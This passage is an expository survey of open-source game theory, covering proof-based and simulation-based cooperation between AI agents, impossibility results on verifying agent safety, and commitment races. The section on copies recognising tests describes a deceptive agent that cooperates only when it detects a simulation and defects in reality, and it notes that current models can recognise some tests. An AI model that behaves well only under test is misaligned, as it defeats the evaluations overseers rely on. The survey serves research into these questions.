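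PrudentBot therefore runs its second test in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. In this system it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The rest of the proof has the same circular structure as the proof for two FairBots, and PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself. Barasz and colleagues warn that if PrudentBot ran both tests in the same system, it would not cooperate with copies of itself.

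With the standard payoffs, the three programs get the following against each opponent.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | Exact copy | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to consider how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a program looks only for proofs about how its opponent behaves towards it. If that program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return, just as a program that cooperates with everyone would. The first program can't distinguish the two, so it has to treat them alike.

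PrudentBot does at least as well as the others against every opponent in the table, but no program does best against all possible opponents. For any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot gets 0 against TrollBot, while a program that cooperates with everyone gets 2. The researchers don't expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but they have no formal reason to exclude one.

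### Searching with a limit

A program that searches through all possible proofs will never stop if there is no proof to find, so a real machine has to limit its search. Critch and colleagues therefore study DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which follows FairBot's rule but considers only proofs of at most *k* characters.

The size of *k* can change the result. With a limit of 10 characters, CupodBot cannot write down a proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets −1. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for the proof, so CupodBot defects.

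When two DupocBots meet, each needs a proof of at most *k* characters about a program that itself searches through every proof of up to *k* characters. The argument from Löb's theorem uses only the fact that if a short enough proof exists, the search will find it. This avoids following the search step by step, which would make the proof far too long. The proof does have to mention *k*, but even an enormous number takes few characters to write. A billion, for example, has only ten digits. As *k* increases, the required proof therefore grows much more slowly than *k* and eventually fits within the limit. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length in 2019, which implies that two DupocBots cooperate whenever *k* is large enough.

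The theorem guarantees that some value of *k* is large enough but does not give one. The search can also be very slow. Critch and colleagues assume for simplicity that the programs try every string of characters in alphabetical order, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are 50¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters. But the theorem holds for any search order, and if both programs tried the proof of their own cooperation first, they would finish in a fraction of a second. Two agents could also send each other a suggested proof along with their designs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a better search method could reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer.

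Like other conditional cooperators, DupocBot rewards opponents that are easy to predict. A cooperative program whose code is too tangled to analyse gets −1 against it. Roughly, DupocBot cooperates with any program that always cooperates with agents whose cooperation is easy to verify. Critch and colleagues leave open whether a population containing DupocBots would evolve until every member rewarded easily verified cooperation.

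### Rice's theorem and the choice of design

The best-known objection to predicting programs from their text is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If some programs have a certain property in their behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the program has that property.

"Cooperates with the prime-seeker" is a property of this kind. Suppose the coral-grower's program first runs another calculation and cooperates only if that calculation finishes. A method that could always predict such programs could also determine whether any given calculation will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this.

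The theorem covers what programs do, not how they are written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can decide. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but it does not imply that any particular program is unpredictable. For example, there are proofs of what FairBot and PrudentBot do against many opponents.

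An agent that wants others to trust it can choose a design that is easy to prove things about. The inspector doesn't need to be able to judge every possible design, since it can defect whenever it finds no proof. DupocBot works this way, so it sometimes misses a chance to cooperate but never cooperates with a defector.

In the trade of sea for processors, both agents must also act at a fixed moment. Each can therefore do only a limited amount of calculation first, and an inspector could in principle follow that calculation to its end. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that a time limit makes every rule checkable, but that a checker that is always right must run for almost the whole limit on at least one program. So no shortcut works for every program, although an inspector may find one for a design that its owner has made simple.

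### The impossibility papers of 2026

Several papers from 2026 apply these old results to AI agents. Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs and decides which may run. One rule is that a program must never open a safe. The gatekeeper can eventually confirm that a program breaks this rule by watching it run, but no method can confirm every program that obeys it. For example, a program could test even numbers one after another and open the safe if it found one above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. This program obeys the rule only if no such number exists, which mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century but never proved.

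Two other rules are harder still to check: a program's published output must not depend on a secret, and the program must eventually answer every request. For either rule, no method can confirm every program that complies, or every program that doesn't. This matters more for lasting promises than for a single trade. If the coral-grower promises never to attack, the prime-seeker may one day see it attack, but years of peace will not prove that it never will.

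Pérez-Acle states that the ingredients of these results are classical and that he does not claim gatekeeping is hopeless. A gatekeeper can still keep a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, he found that the difficulty was not typical and came from programs built to cause it. That would reassure a gatekeeper facing random programs more than an inspector facing a rival, because the rival may have built its program to be difficult.

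Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, apply Rice's theorem to agents that consist of a language model and a computer on which the model can run programs. They describe an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To know whether this agent is safe, an inspector has to know whether the harmless program ever finishes. They also show that any algorithm meant to predict the safety of every agent gets at least one agent wrong.

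If an agent's memory and running time are limited, its safety becomes decidable. But Franco and Gershenson show that the problem is then PSPACE-complete, so every known general method can take exponentially long in the worst case. They also find that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe in a group. This affects the proofs about FairBot less, because each one is about a particular pair of programs.

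Gumbau Mezquita makes the strongest claim, arguing that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will survive the next change. He adds that a more capable supervisor would not help, because it would need a supervisor of its own. He concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving.

This conclusion is stronger than his theorem supports. As Gumbau Mezquita points out, the theorem about rewriting is Rice's theorem applied one level up, to the property of staying safe. It rules out a single test for all self-modifying systems. It does not stop a particular agent from adopting a rule to make only changes that it can prove will preserve a promise, though such an agent would have to pass up some useful changes, and the proofs might be very hard to find.

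Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that designers can avoid the problem by building only systems that are guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita also responds to this proposal, saying that it makes it possible to check one fixed system but gives no guarantee across all the systems it might become. For a single trade, the prime-seeker only needs to know about one system at one moment. None of the three papers rules out that a superintelligence could give the prime-seeker a design it could check, but they also don't show that a design simple enough to check could do everything a superintelligence does.

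### When a search fails

Even for simple programs that always halt, some true facts may require impractically long proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to failed searches. Suppose a program looks for a proof of at most *k* characters and finds none. To predict the first program, another program may have to prove that the search fails, and that proof may itself need more than *k* characters.

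They show this with a program called AntiBot, which plays against a copy of itself. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that it will defect. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It can't find such a proof, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. Now suppose that whenever a search with limit *k* failed, what the program does as a result could be proved in at most *k* characters. Then there would be a proof of at most *k* characters that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would have found it. But its search failed, so proving the result of a failed search must sometimes take more than *k* characters.

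The difficulty affects DupocBot when it meets a program called CupodTrollBot, which defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CupodBot's and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot's text is different, so no such proof exists, and CupodTrollBot always cooperates with DupocBot.

DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove within *k* characters that CupodTrollBot will cooperate. But CupodTrollBot cooperates only because its own proof search, which has the same limit, fails. If a proof of that failure fits within *k* characters, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodTrollBot still cooperates and gets −1.

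Nobody knows which of these happens. Duclaux and colleagues show that if DupocBot does find the proof, this would settle an open problem in logic. The problem concerns the statement that no proof of at most *n* characters leads to a contradiction. The programs' proof system can prove this statement for any particular *n*, because there are only finitely many proofs to check. Logicians know that the length of any proof of this statement must be at least *n* raised to some positive power, but they do not know whether a proof of about *n* characters exists. If DupocBot could prove within its limit that CupodTrollBot cooperates, then a proof of about that length would exist.

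CupodTrollBot's owner could probably avoid the problem with a small change, by having it compare the two texts character by character instead of searching for a proof that they are the same. With a large enough limit, it would make the same choices, and DupocBot could predict them by working through a short comparison. An agent that wants to be predictable therefore has a reason to avoid decisions that depend on a long search finding nothing.

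Such a simple change isn't possible for PrudentBot, because it relies on proving that searches fail. Its second test requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and an opponent that decides by proof defects because its search for a proof fails. When there are no limits on the search, PrudentBot can prove this by using a stronger system for the second test. Duclaux and colleagues wrote a version that must pass both tests within the same limit. Whether it cooperates with a copy of itself or with DupocBot depends on how long the proofs of failure are. If those proofs don't fit within the limit, both pairs defect.

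Barasz and colleagues expected all their results to hold for programs with limited proofs, given the right parameters. Critch and colleagues were less sure that this could be proved with existing logic, and the new result supports their caution. However, a PrudentBot with a larger limit for its second test might still work as Barasz and colleagues intended.

### What the Lean formalization settles

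Even specialists make mistakes about such programs. DIMCID is a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply its opponent's defection. Critch and colleagues stated that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, it defects against every opponent. In logic, "if I cooperate, you defect" counts as true whenever "I cooperate" is false. A proof that DIMCID defects would therefore also prove the statement that makes it defect, and by Löb's theorem there is a proof that it defects.

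To guard against errors like this, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines in about two months. Readers don't have to trust the agents, because Lean checks their proofs, but they do have to trust Lean itself, ten basic definitions, and a library of logic that the project builds on.

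The project covers twelve programs, which make 78 pairs, counting each program's match against itself. It settles 69 of them. For the other nine, including DupocBot against CupodTrollBot, it proves the outcome in each possible case but leaves open which case is true.

One of the settled pairs is DupocBot against CupodBot. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they could not prove it. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's text produces CupodBot's, which suggests that the two programs must make opposite choices. But Critch and colleagues saw that this argument is flawed because the exchange does not change the proof checker, which might treat the two words differently. A fact about defection might then have a longer proof than the matching fact about cooperation.

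Duclaux and colleagues removed the flaw by designing a proof system that treats the two actions alike. Its axioms say that one action is the number 0 and the other is 1, but not which is which. Exchanging the two actions therefore turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. As a result, the two programs' searches either both succeed or both fail, and in either case the programs make opposite choices. DupocBot can't be the cooperator, because it never cooperates with a defector. So it defects and gets 3, and CupodBot gets −1, whatever the limit. This settles the question for their proof system, but not for systems that lack the symmetry.

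They also used these results to study which programs owners would choose. They looked for every equilibrium among eight programs, using the same standard payoffs as here. Some equilibria had full cooperation, one had partial cooperation with an average payoff of 1.5, and others had mutual defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each owner chose DupocBot with probability at least one ninth.

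They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. All of these populations ended in full cooperation on the assumption that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit. On the opposite assumption, 95.9% did. But the simulations reward success over many matches, and the prime-seeker and the coral-grower meet only once. These two agents may never have been through a process that would remove programs that always defect.

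### What the proofs assume

All these results assume that the logic is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If its axioms contradicted each other, FairBot could find a "proof" that DefectBot cooperates, and would get −1. A bug in the proof checker could have the same effect. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots with different axioms can still cooperate if both of their systems accept some common body of reasoning. This works even when one FairBot's axioms include the consistency of Peano Arithmetic and the other's include its inconsistency.

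The results also assume that each program has read the other's true source code. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup. Without it, a valid proof may be about a program that the other agent isn't running.

Finally, the program must determine the action, though some randomness is manageable. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with at least some probability *q* and, if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q*. Two of them with *q* = 0.99 and a large enough limit both cooperate at least 98% of the time. An agent that keeps learning or receives messages after the inspection is harder to deal with, because a proof would have to cover everything it might learn or receive.

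Critch and colleagues' theorems do not depend on any particular programming language, so in principle they could apply to an agent made of learned weights, but someone would have to find a proof about what those weights do. Duclaux and colleagues say much work remains to connect their small programs with large neural networks. The proofs found so far are about programs a few lines long, so they do not resolve Hotz's doubt about practical AI systems.

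## Predicting an agent by running a copy, and agents that predict each other

Nobody knows how to write proofs like FairBot's about a large neural network. But an agent that has another's design may be able to predict it without understanding it, by running a copy and watching what the copy does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) recommend this approach for programs that are hard to interpret, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. An agent that predicts this way also treats two programs alike whenever they act alike, so an extra space in a program's text makes no difference.

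### Why two simulators never finish

Suppose the prime-seeker uses this program:

```
run my opponent's program, with me as its opponent
do whatever it does
```

If the coral-grower always keeps its processors, the prime-seeker can predict this with a single run, and it keeps the sea. But the coral-grower may use the same program. The prime-seeker's program then starts a copy of the coral-grower's, which must run a copy of the prime-seeker's before it can answer, which must run another copy of the coral-grower's, and so on. Every copy waits for the next one, so none of them decides, however fast the computer is.

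In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld notes that the program would work if the owners submitted their programs one after the other. The coral-grower could read the prime-seeker's program first and would then do best to submit one that simply cooperates. In the trade of sea for processors, however, both sides act simultaneously.

### Oesterheld's repair

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, stops the chain by adding a small probability, ε, of cooperating without looking:

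```
with probability ε, cooperate
otherwise, run my opponent's program, with me as its opponent,
and do whatever it does
```

He calls this program the ε-grounded FairBot. When two of them meet, each copy has a chance ε of cooperating immediately, so eventually one does. The copy above it then cooperates in response, as does each copy above that, until the real agents cooperate too.

With ε = 0.05, an agent runs (1 − 0.05)/0.05 = 19 simulations on average, or 20 runs including its own. About one chain in 170 has 100 or more simulations, which could matter to agents that must act at a fixed moment.

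Against an agent that always defects, the program cooperates 5% of the time and loses 1 each time, for an average loss of 0.05. A smaller ε reduces this loss but lengthens the chain.

| ε | Average simulations when two copies meet | Payoff against a constant defector | What the defector gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 19 | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 4 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

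A cooperator gets 2 against the program in every row, so defecting has no advantage. If the coral-grower cooperates with probability *q*, the prime-seeker's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. The coral-grower gains 3 when the prime-seeker cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating itself, so on average it gets 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*. This increases with *q* when ε is less than 2/3. Oesterheld (2022) gives the same limit in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, where two of these programs form a program equilibrium for any positive ε up to 2/3.

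Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. The chain of simulations resembles a repeated game played inside the agents' computers, with the deepest copy playing the first round. Many other strategies for repeated games can become programs in the same way, and each program is as easy to exploit as the strategy it came from. But this doesn't work for strategies that also depend on the player's own last move, because each copy sees only one move by its opponent.

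On AXRP, Filan objected that the chain of simulations is wasteful, because two ε-grounded FairBots keep simulating each other until one randomly stops, whereas two programs that cooperate by proof need only the time it takes to find the proof. Oesterheld largely agreed and suggested that a program could analyse its opponent's code before running it.

The two methods can also work together. Suppose an ε-grounded FairBot meets DupocBot, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will. If DupocBot finds such a proof, it cooperates, and the ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates too, whether it copies DupocBot's move or cooperates without running it. By Löb's theorem, this means the proof exists. Oesterheld shows that PrudentBot needs a small change, because an ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot has to accept opponents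 that defect against such a program at least 95% of the time. The prime-seeker and the coral-grower could thus cooperate without agreeing on a method, which two different versions of CliqueBot could not do.

### More than two agents

With three agents, each program would have to simulate the two others, and each of those simulations would have to simulate two more. The number of copies then tends to grow too fast for random stopping to end the process. Cooper and colleagues calculate that when ε is below one half, the probability of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5% for ε = 0.05.

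In this solution, each program first sets how deep its simulations will go by reading down a list of random numbers until it finds one below ε. Its "time step" is how many numbers came before that one. A program at step 0 acts immediately. A program at a later step runs all the programs at every earlier step by giving them the same list with some numbers removed from the front. Every copy is at an earlier step than the program that started it, so the process has to end. Many of the copies are duplicates, and running them all can take infinitely long on average. Storing and reusing each result makes the average time finite.

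A copy cannot tell how many steps come after its own, so it does not know whether it is a simulation. It is like a player in a repeated game who does not know which round is the last.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that all read the same list of random numbers can sustain much the same wide range of outcomes as DiGiovanni and Clifton's commitment devices, as long as each player gets more than it would if the others punished it.

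Without a shared list, agents cannot reach some of these outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate can also try to run off with the gold. The first two who try, in numerical order, get 14 each, and everyone else gets nothing. A pirate can instead hire a lawyer. If at least two pirates do, everyone gets 9, but a single lawyer cannot stop a thief.

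Suppose the first pirate steals three quarters of the time. Each of the other two simulates him independently and sees him steal three quarters of the time, so they both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the thief averages 10.75 pieces. If they punish him by stealing instead, he averages about 10.66. Both averages are more than the 10 pieces he would get by cooperating, so he gains by stealing. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot keep all three pirates cooperating unless they share a source of randomness. The proof does not cover programs that respond to a thief by running forever.

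The trade of sea for processors avoids this difficulty. Each agent gains 3 if the other cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates itself, and its payoff is the sum of the two. In games with payoffs of this form, separate random numbers are enough to sustain mutual cooperation, but also unfair bargains. For example, the prime-seeker might always cooperate while the coral-grower cooperates 40% of the time. The prime-seeker would average 0.2 and the coral-grower 2.6. Both would do better than the 0 they would get from mutual defection, so this can be an equilibrium too.

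### When the option to simulate helps or harms

Often only one side can simulate the other, and doing so takes resources. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the AI is honest, it will earn $50,000, which Alice and Bobble will split. But Bobble could have told it to take everything, so Alice turns the offer down if she can't simulate the AI.

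Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI, Bobble, and learn exactly what it will do. If Bobble were always honest, Alice would save her money and trust it blindly, which would tempt Bobble to cheat. In the equilibrium that Kovařík and colleagues find, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

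If the price of simulation fell to $1,000, Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time, but Alice would simulate exactly as often as before, because her rate depends on what Bobble could gain by cheating, which the price doesn't affect. The equilibrium in which she refuses the offer would also remain, so simulation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if simulation takes few enough resources, it makes possible an equilibrium that is better for both players in games where lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle. In other games, simulation can do harm. When one player's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit. In another example, two partners start a successful business and one of them chooses a password to protect the profits. The other doesn't dare guess it, because a wrong guess means prison. If he could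 simulate his partner, he would learn the password and steal the money. His partner would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so both would be better off if simulation took too many resources to use.

Alice's simulation revealed the AI's exact choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) instead considers agents that make random choices nobody can foresee, so a simulator learns only the odds. In its example, Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob's robot. She gets $20,000 if the robot is honest and loses the $100,000 if it steals. Analysing the robot costs her $2,000.

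Bob knows that Alice will not refuse a robot that is honest 99% of the time, so he can reduce its honesty to about 83%, where she is only just willing to lend. But at that level she expects almost no profit from the loan, so she cannot recover the $2,000 and has no reason to analyse the robot. Bob then has no reason to make it honest at all, and the only equilibrium is again that Alice walks away.

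The deal can still work if Alice can also trust the robot partly, with smaller gains and losses, and the robot can't tell how far she trusts it. If its honesty falls below about 88%, she will switch from full to partial trust, which is worse for Bob. He therefore has a reason to keep its honesty at that level, where full trust earns her nearly $6,000 on average, more than the cost of the analysis. In equilibrium, Bob still occasionally submits a robot that always steals, but both sides profit if the analysis is cheap enough.

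Both papers assume that a simulator uses what it learns to maximize its own payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a simulator would defect whatever the simulation showed, so simulating would not help it. The ε-grounded FairBot achieves cooperation because its code commits it to cooperate when its simulated opponent does, even though defecting would give it a higher payoff.

### When a copy can recognise a test

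All of this assumes that the copy behaves as the real agent will. Now suppose the coral-grower runs this program:

```
if this is a test, cooperate
otherwise, defect
```

Even if the prime-seeker runs a perfect copy of the coral-grower a million times and the copy cooperates every time, the real coral-grower will still keep its processors. The copy is accurate, but it reaches the line about tests in circumstances the real agent will never be in, so the simulations provide no evidence about the other line.

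A deceiver gains less if it sometimes fails to tell tests from reality. Suppose the prime-seeker runs one copy of the coral-grower and does whatever the copy does. The coral-grower can tell tests from reality with probability *a*, and cooperates when it thinks it is in a test. The prime-seeker then cooperates with probability *a*, which is worth 3*a* to the coral-grower on average. The coral-grower also mistakes the real interaction for a test with probability 1 − *a*, and loses 1 by cooperating. Its average payoff is 4*a* − 1, compared with 2 if it always cooperated. With the standard payoffs, deception therefore gives it a higher payoff only if it can tell tests from reality more than 75% of the time.

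If the prime-seeker runs five copies in different surroundings and cooperates only when all five do, the threshold rises to about 93%. But this assumes the coral-grower's mistakes are independent. If every test has the same flaw, a coral-grower that notices it will pass all five.

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies two agents that watch a simulation of their own meeting before they act. With a single simulation, they still defect, because the real agents have seen a simulation and so know that they are real and that no other agent will react to what they do. This is equivalent to playing the Prisoner's Dilemma twice when only the second round counts.

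The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on. To keep the chain finite, the device has a 1% chance of not starting a new simulation each time. An agent that has watched fifty nested simulations has a 1% chance of being real. Otherwise, it is part of a simulation that other agents are watching.

Suppose all the agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. An agent that cooperates has an expected payoff of 2. An agent that defects gets 3 if it is real, but if it is simulated, the real agents will both defect and get 0, so its expected payoff is 0.03. Both agents therefore do better by cooperating. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. It therefore has some of the same drawbacks. For example, one agent could extort an unfair share by threatening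 to defect.

The agents must care only about what happens in the real world, and they must be unable to tell the simulations from it. The prime-seeker would have trouble meeting the second condition. Its copy of the coral-grower needs to receive everything the real coral-grower will receive before acting. If the real one is expecting a message signed by a third party, and the prime-seeker can't forge the signature, the copy will notice that the message is missing. The copy may also check the date or look for slight errors in the simulated sea. Kovařík and colleagues warned in 2023 that convincing simulations may become harder to create as situations get more complicated and AI agents more capable. Current AI models can already recognise some tests.

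### Agents that defy prediction

An agent may also try to prove predictions about it wrong. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that nobody could predict such an agent, even in principle. Suppose a predictor wants to know what another person, the avoider, will choose, and the avoider wants above all to prove the prediction wrong. If the avoider knows as much as the predictor and reasons as well, he can repeat the predictor's calculation, arrive at the same prediction, and do something else. The argument does not rely on randomness in physics.

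Reversing the prediction doesn't help a predictor that expects the avoider to act against it. Lewis and Richardson explain in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* that the avoider repeats the whole calculation, including any reversals, and acts against the final answer.

Their own objection, published in 1966, is about computing time. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, so the more he calculates, the more she must calculate. But he has to repeat her work, so his task also grows with hers. Suppose each needs one more unit of calculation than the other has. Then they can't both finish. If the predictor has 100 units and the avoider has 80, only she finishes, so he never learns the prediction and it comes true. If he has 120, only he finishes, and she has to guess.

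Scriven's argument requires both the predictor and the avoider to finish their calculations. If the predictor runs out of time, her failure shows only that she needed a better computer. If the avoider runs out of time, he can't defy the prediction. Lewis and Richardson think the mistake is easy to make because two similar statements are true. For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict him, and for any predictor, there could be an avoider with enough to escape her. But it doesn't follow that any avoider could escape every predictor.

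Scriven could reply that the avoider has no deadline and waits until the predictor has finished. But the predictor could also wait for the avoider, and then neither would ever stop, like the two simulators at the start. In the trade of sea for processors, both agents have a deadline, so the outcome depends on which can calculate more before then.

#### Private and visible predictions

An avoider can defy a prediction only if it sees the prediction or can reproduce it. If the prime-seeker seals its prediction in a file and the coral-grower can't work it out, the prediction doesn't affect the coral-grower's choice and can be correct.

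When the agent does see the prediction, whether it comes true depends on how the agent reacts. If the agent does whatever it is told it will do, a prediction of either cooperation or defection comes true, and if it always does the opposite, both are false. Predicting a probability can help. If an agent told "you will cooperate with probability *p*" then cooperates with probability 1 − *p*, a prediction of 50% is accurate. But if the agent defects whenever *p* is at least 50% and cooperates whenever it is lower, no announced prediction can be accurate.

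Philosophers have used such cases to clarify what determinism implies. Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that an observer outside a deterministic universe could in principle predict everything in it, but a predictor inside it could not, because its own predictions are among the events it would have to predict. In 2019 Jenann Ismael discussed a device built to do the opposite of any prediction it receives. Such a device would be easy to build even in a world where the past fixes everything that happens, so determinism doesn't guarantee that someone in that world can correctly tell the device what it will do.

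Mutual transparency makes it hard to keep predictions private. The coral-grower has the prime-seeker's design, so it can try to reproduce any prediction the prime-seeker makes. The prediction stays private only if the coral-grower runs out of time, or if the prediction depends on something not in the design, such as a random number the prime-seeker draws later.

Still, the coral-grower gains little by defying predictions in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A conditional cooperator defects if it cannot finish its prediction, so a coral-grower that out-calculates it gets 0. The coral-grower does better against an ε-grounded FairBot. If it runs a copy of the FairBot and does the opposite of whatever the copy does, then with ε = 0.05 the FairBot cooperates about 51% of the time and the coral-grower about 49%. The coral-grower averages about 1.05, but it could have had 2 by cooperating. Defying predictions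 is more valuable in games like the one with the password, where a predictable agent loses something.

### Limits on mutual prediction

The physicist David Wolpert proved in *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) that some pairs of predictors cannot both succeed, whatever their computing power and the laws of physics. Two agents therefore cannot always predict each other, however much time they have, though Lewis and Richardson's objection might suggest that enough time would let them.

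Suppose each agent has a machine that answers yes-or-no questions about the other's machine. The prime-seeker asks its machine, "Will the coral-grower's machine answer yes?" The coral-grower asks its own, "Will the prime-seeker's machine answer no?" If the prime-seeker's machine correctly answers yes, the coral-grower's machine also answers yes, which wrongly predicts that the prime-seeker's machine answers no. If the prime-seeker's machine correctly answers no, the coral-grower's machine also answers no, which wrongly predicts that the prime-seeker's machine answers yes. At least one of the machines must therefore be wrong or fail to answer.

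The argument assumes that each owner chooses its question independently and that the machines are never wrong. One machine could still predict the other perfectly, or both could be right most of the time. The contradiction also disappears if the owners ask matching questions. Two conditional cooperators can both ask, "Will the other cooperate?", and both correctly answer yes. Wolpert's result rules out a pair of machines that can answer every question about each other, but it doesn't rule out the two agents predicting each other in the trade.

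In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and H. Peyton Young found a different obstacle. They studied players who meet many times and try to learn each other's behaviour from past moves. Their example is based on matching pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they don't. The payoffs differ slightly from the usual ones, and neither player knows the other's payoffs.

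If the first player learns to expect heads, it shows heads too. The second player sees this and switches to tails, which makes the first player's expectation wrong. Foster and Young proved that in some games of this kind, rational players cannot learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. Their forecasts remain substantially wrong for a positive fraction of the time.

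Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply to the prime-seeker and the coral-grower. Its players observe only moves, while agents that could read each other's designs might learn the payoffs directly. The prime-seeker and the coral-grower also meet only once. The theorem still shows why a long record of past behaviour may be a poor substitute for inspection when each side adapts to the other.

### Committing first and refusing to look

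An agent that predicts another and then picks its best reply is in effect moving second, which can be a disadvantage. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) show this with the following game, where the first number in each cell is the prime-seeker's payoff.

| | Coral-grower plays left | Coral-grower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Prime-seeker plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Prime-seeker plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

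If neither agent can simulate the other, the coral-grower plays left, which is better for it whatever the prime-seeker does. The prime-seeker expects this, plays down and gets 2. If the prime-seeker can simulate the coral-grower without using any resources, and the coral-grower knows this, the coral-grower can play right instead. The prime-seeker sees this in the simulation and does best to play up. The coral-grower then gets 2, and the prime-seeker gets 1, which is less than it got when it couldn't simulate the coral-grower.

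In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races Problem*, a LessWrong post, that this could become dangerous among powerful AI systems. Suppose two agents must divide 10 units, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than 10. If the coral-grower binds itself to demand 8, a prime-seeker that picks its best reply will accept 2. The prime-seeker has the same reason to bind itself first, so each agent has an incentive to commit as early as possible, perhaps before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other. They get nothing if both commit to demanding 8.

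A faster computer does not necessarily help in such a race. An agent that finishes simulating its rival may discover that the rival has already committed to a demand, and must then choose between accepting it and getting nothing. An agent too slow to run the simulation might have held out for more, and a rival that knew this would have had less reason to make an extreme demand.

Refusing to examine another agent can therefore protect an agent from threats, because a commitment puts no pressure on an agent that will never learn about it. But in the trade of sea for processors, a prime-seeker that refuses to examine the coral-grower cannot be a conditional cooperator, so it must either risk exploitation or give up mutual cooperation. Committing early to defect also gives up mutual cooperation, so an agent has no reason to race to defect against a conditional cooperator.

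The two agents could still race over how to share the benefits. The coral-grower might commit to the unfair bargain described earlier, in which it cooperates only 40% of the time, and to defecting against any agent that refuses. The prime-seeker's best reply is to accept. The prime-seeker could also try to impose the same terms on the coral-grower.

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races occur only between agents that give way to anyone who commits first. An agent can instead decide how to treat unfair demands before it knows what they will be. Suppose the prime-seeker thinks an equal split of the 10 units is fair. If the coral-grower demands 8, the prime-seeker accepts 60% of the time and otherwise refuses, which leaves both with nothing. The coral-grower then averages 4.8 units, less than the 5 it would get by asking for half, and committing earlier would not change this.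 The prime-seeker averages 1.2 when it could have taken 2, but a coral-grower that can predict this policy has no reason to demand 8.

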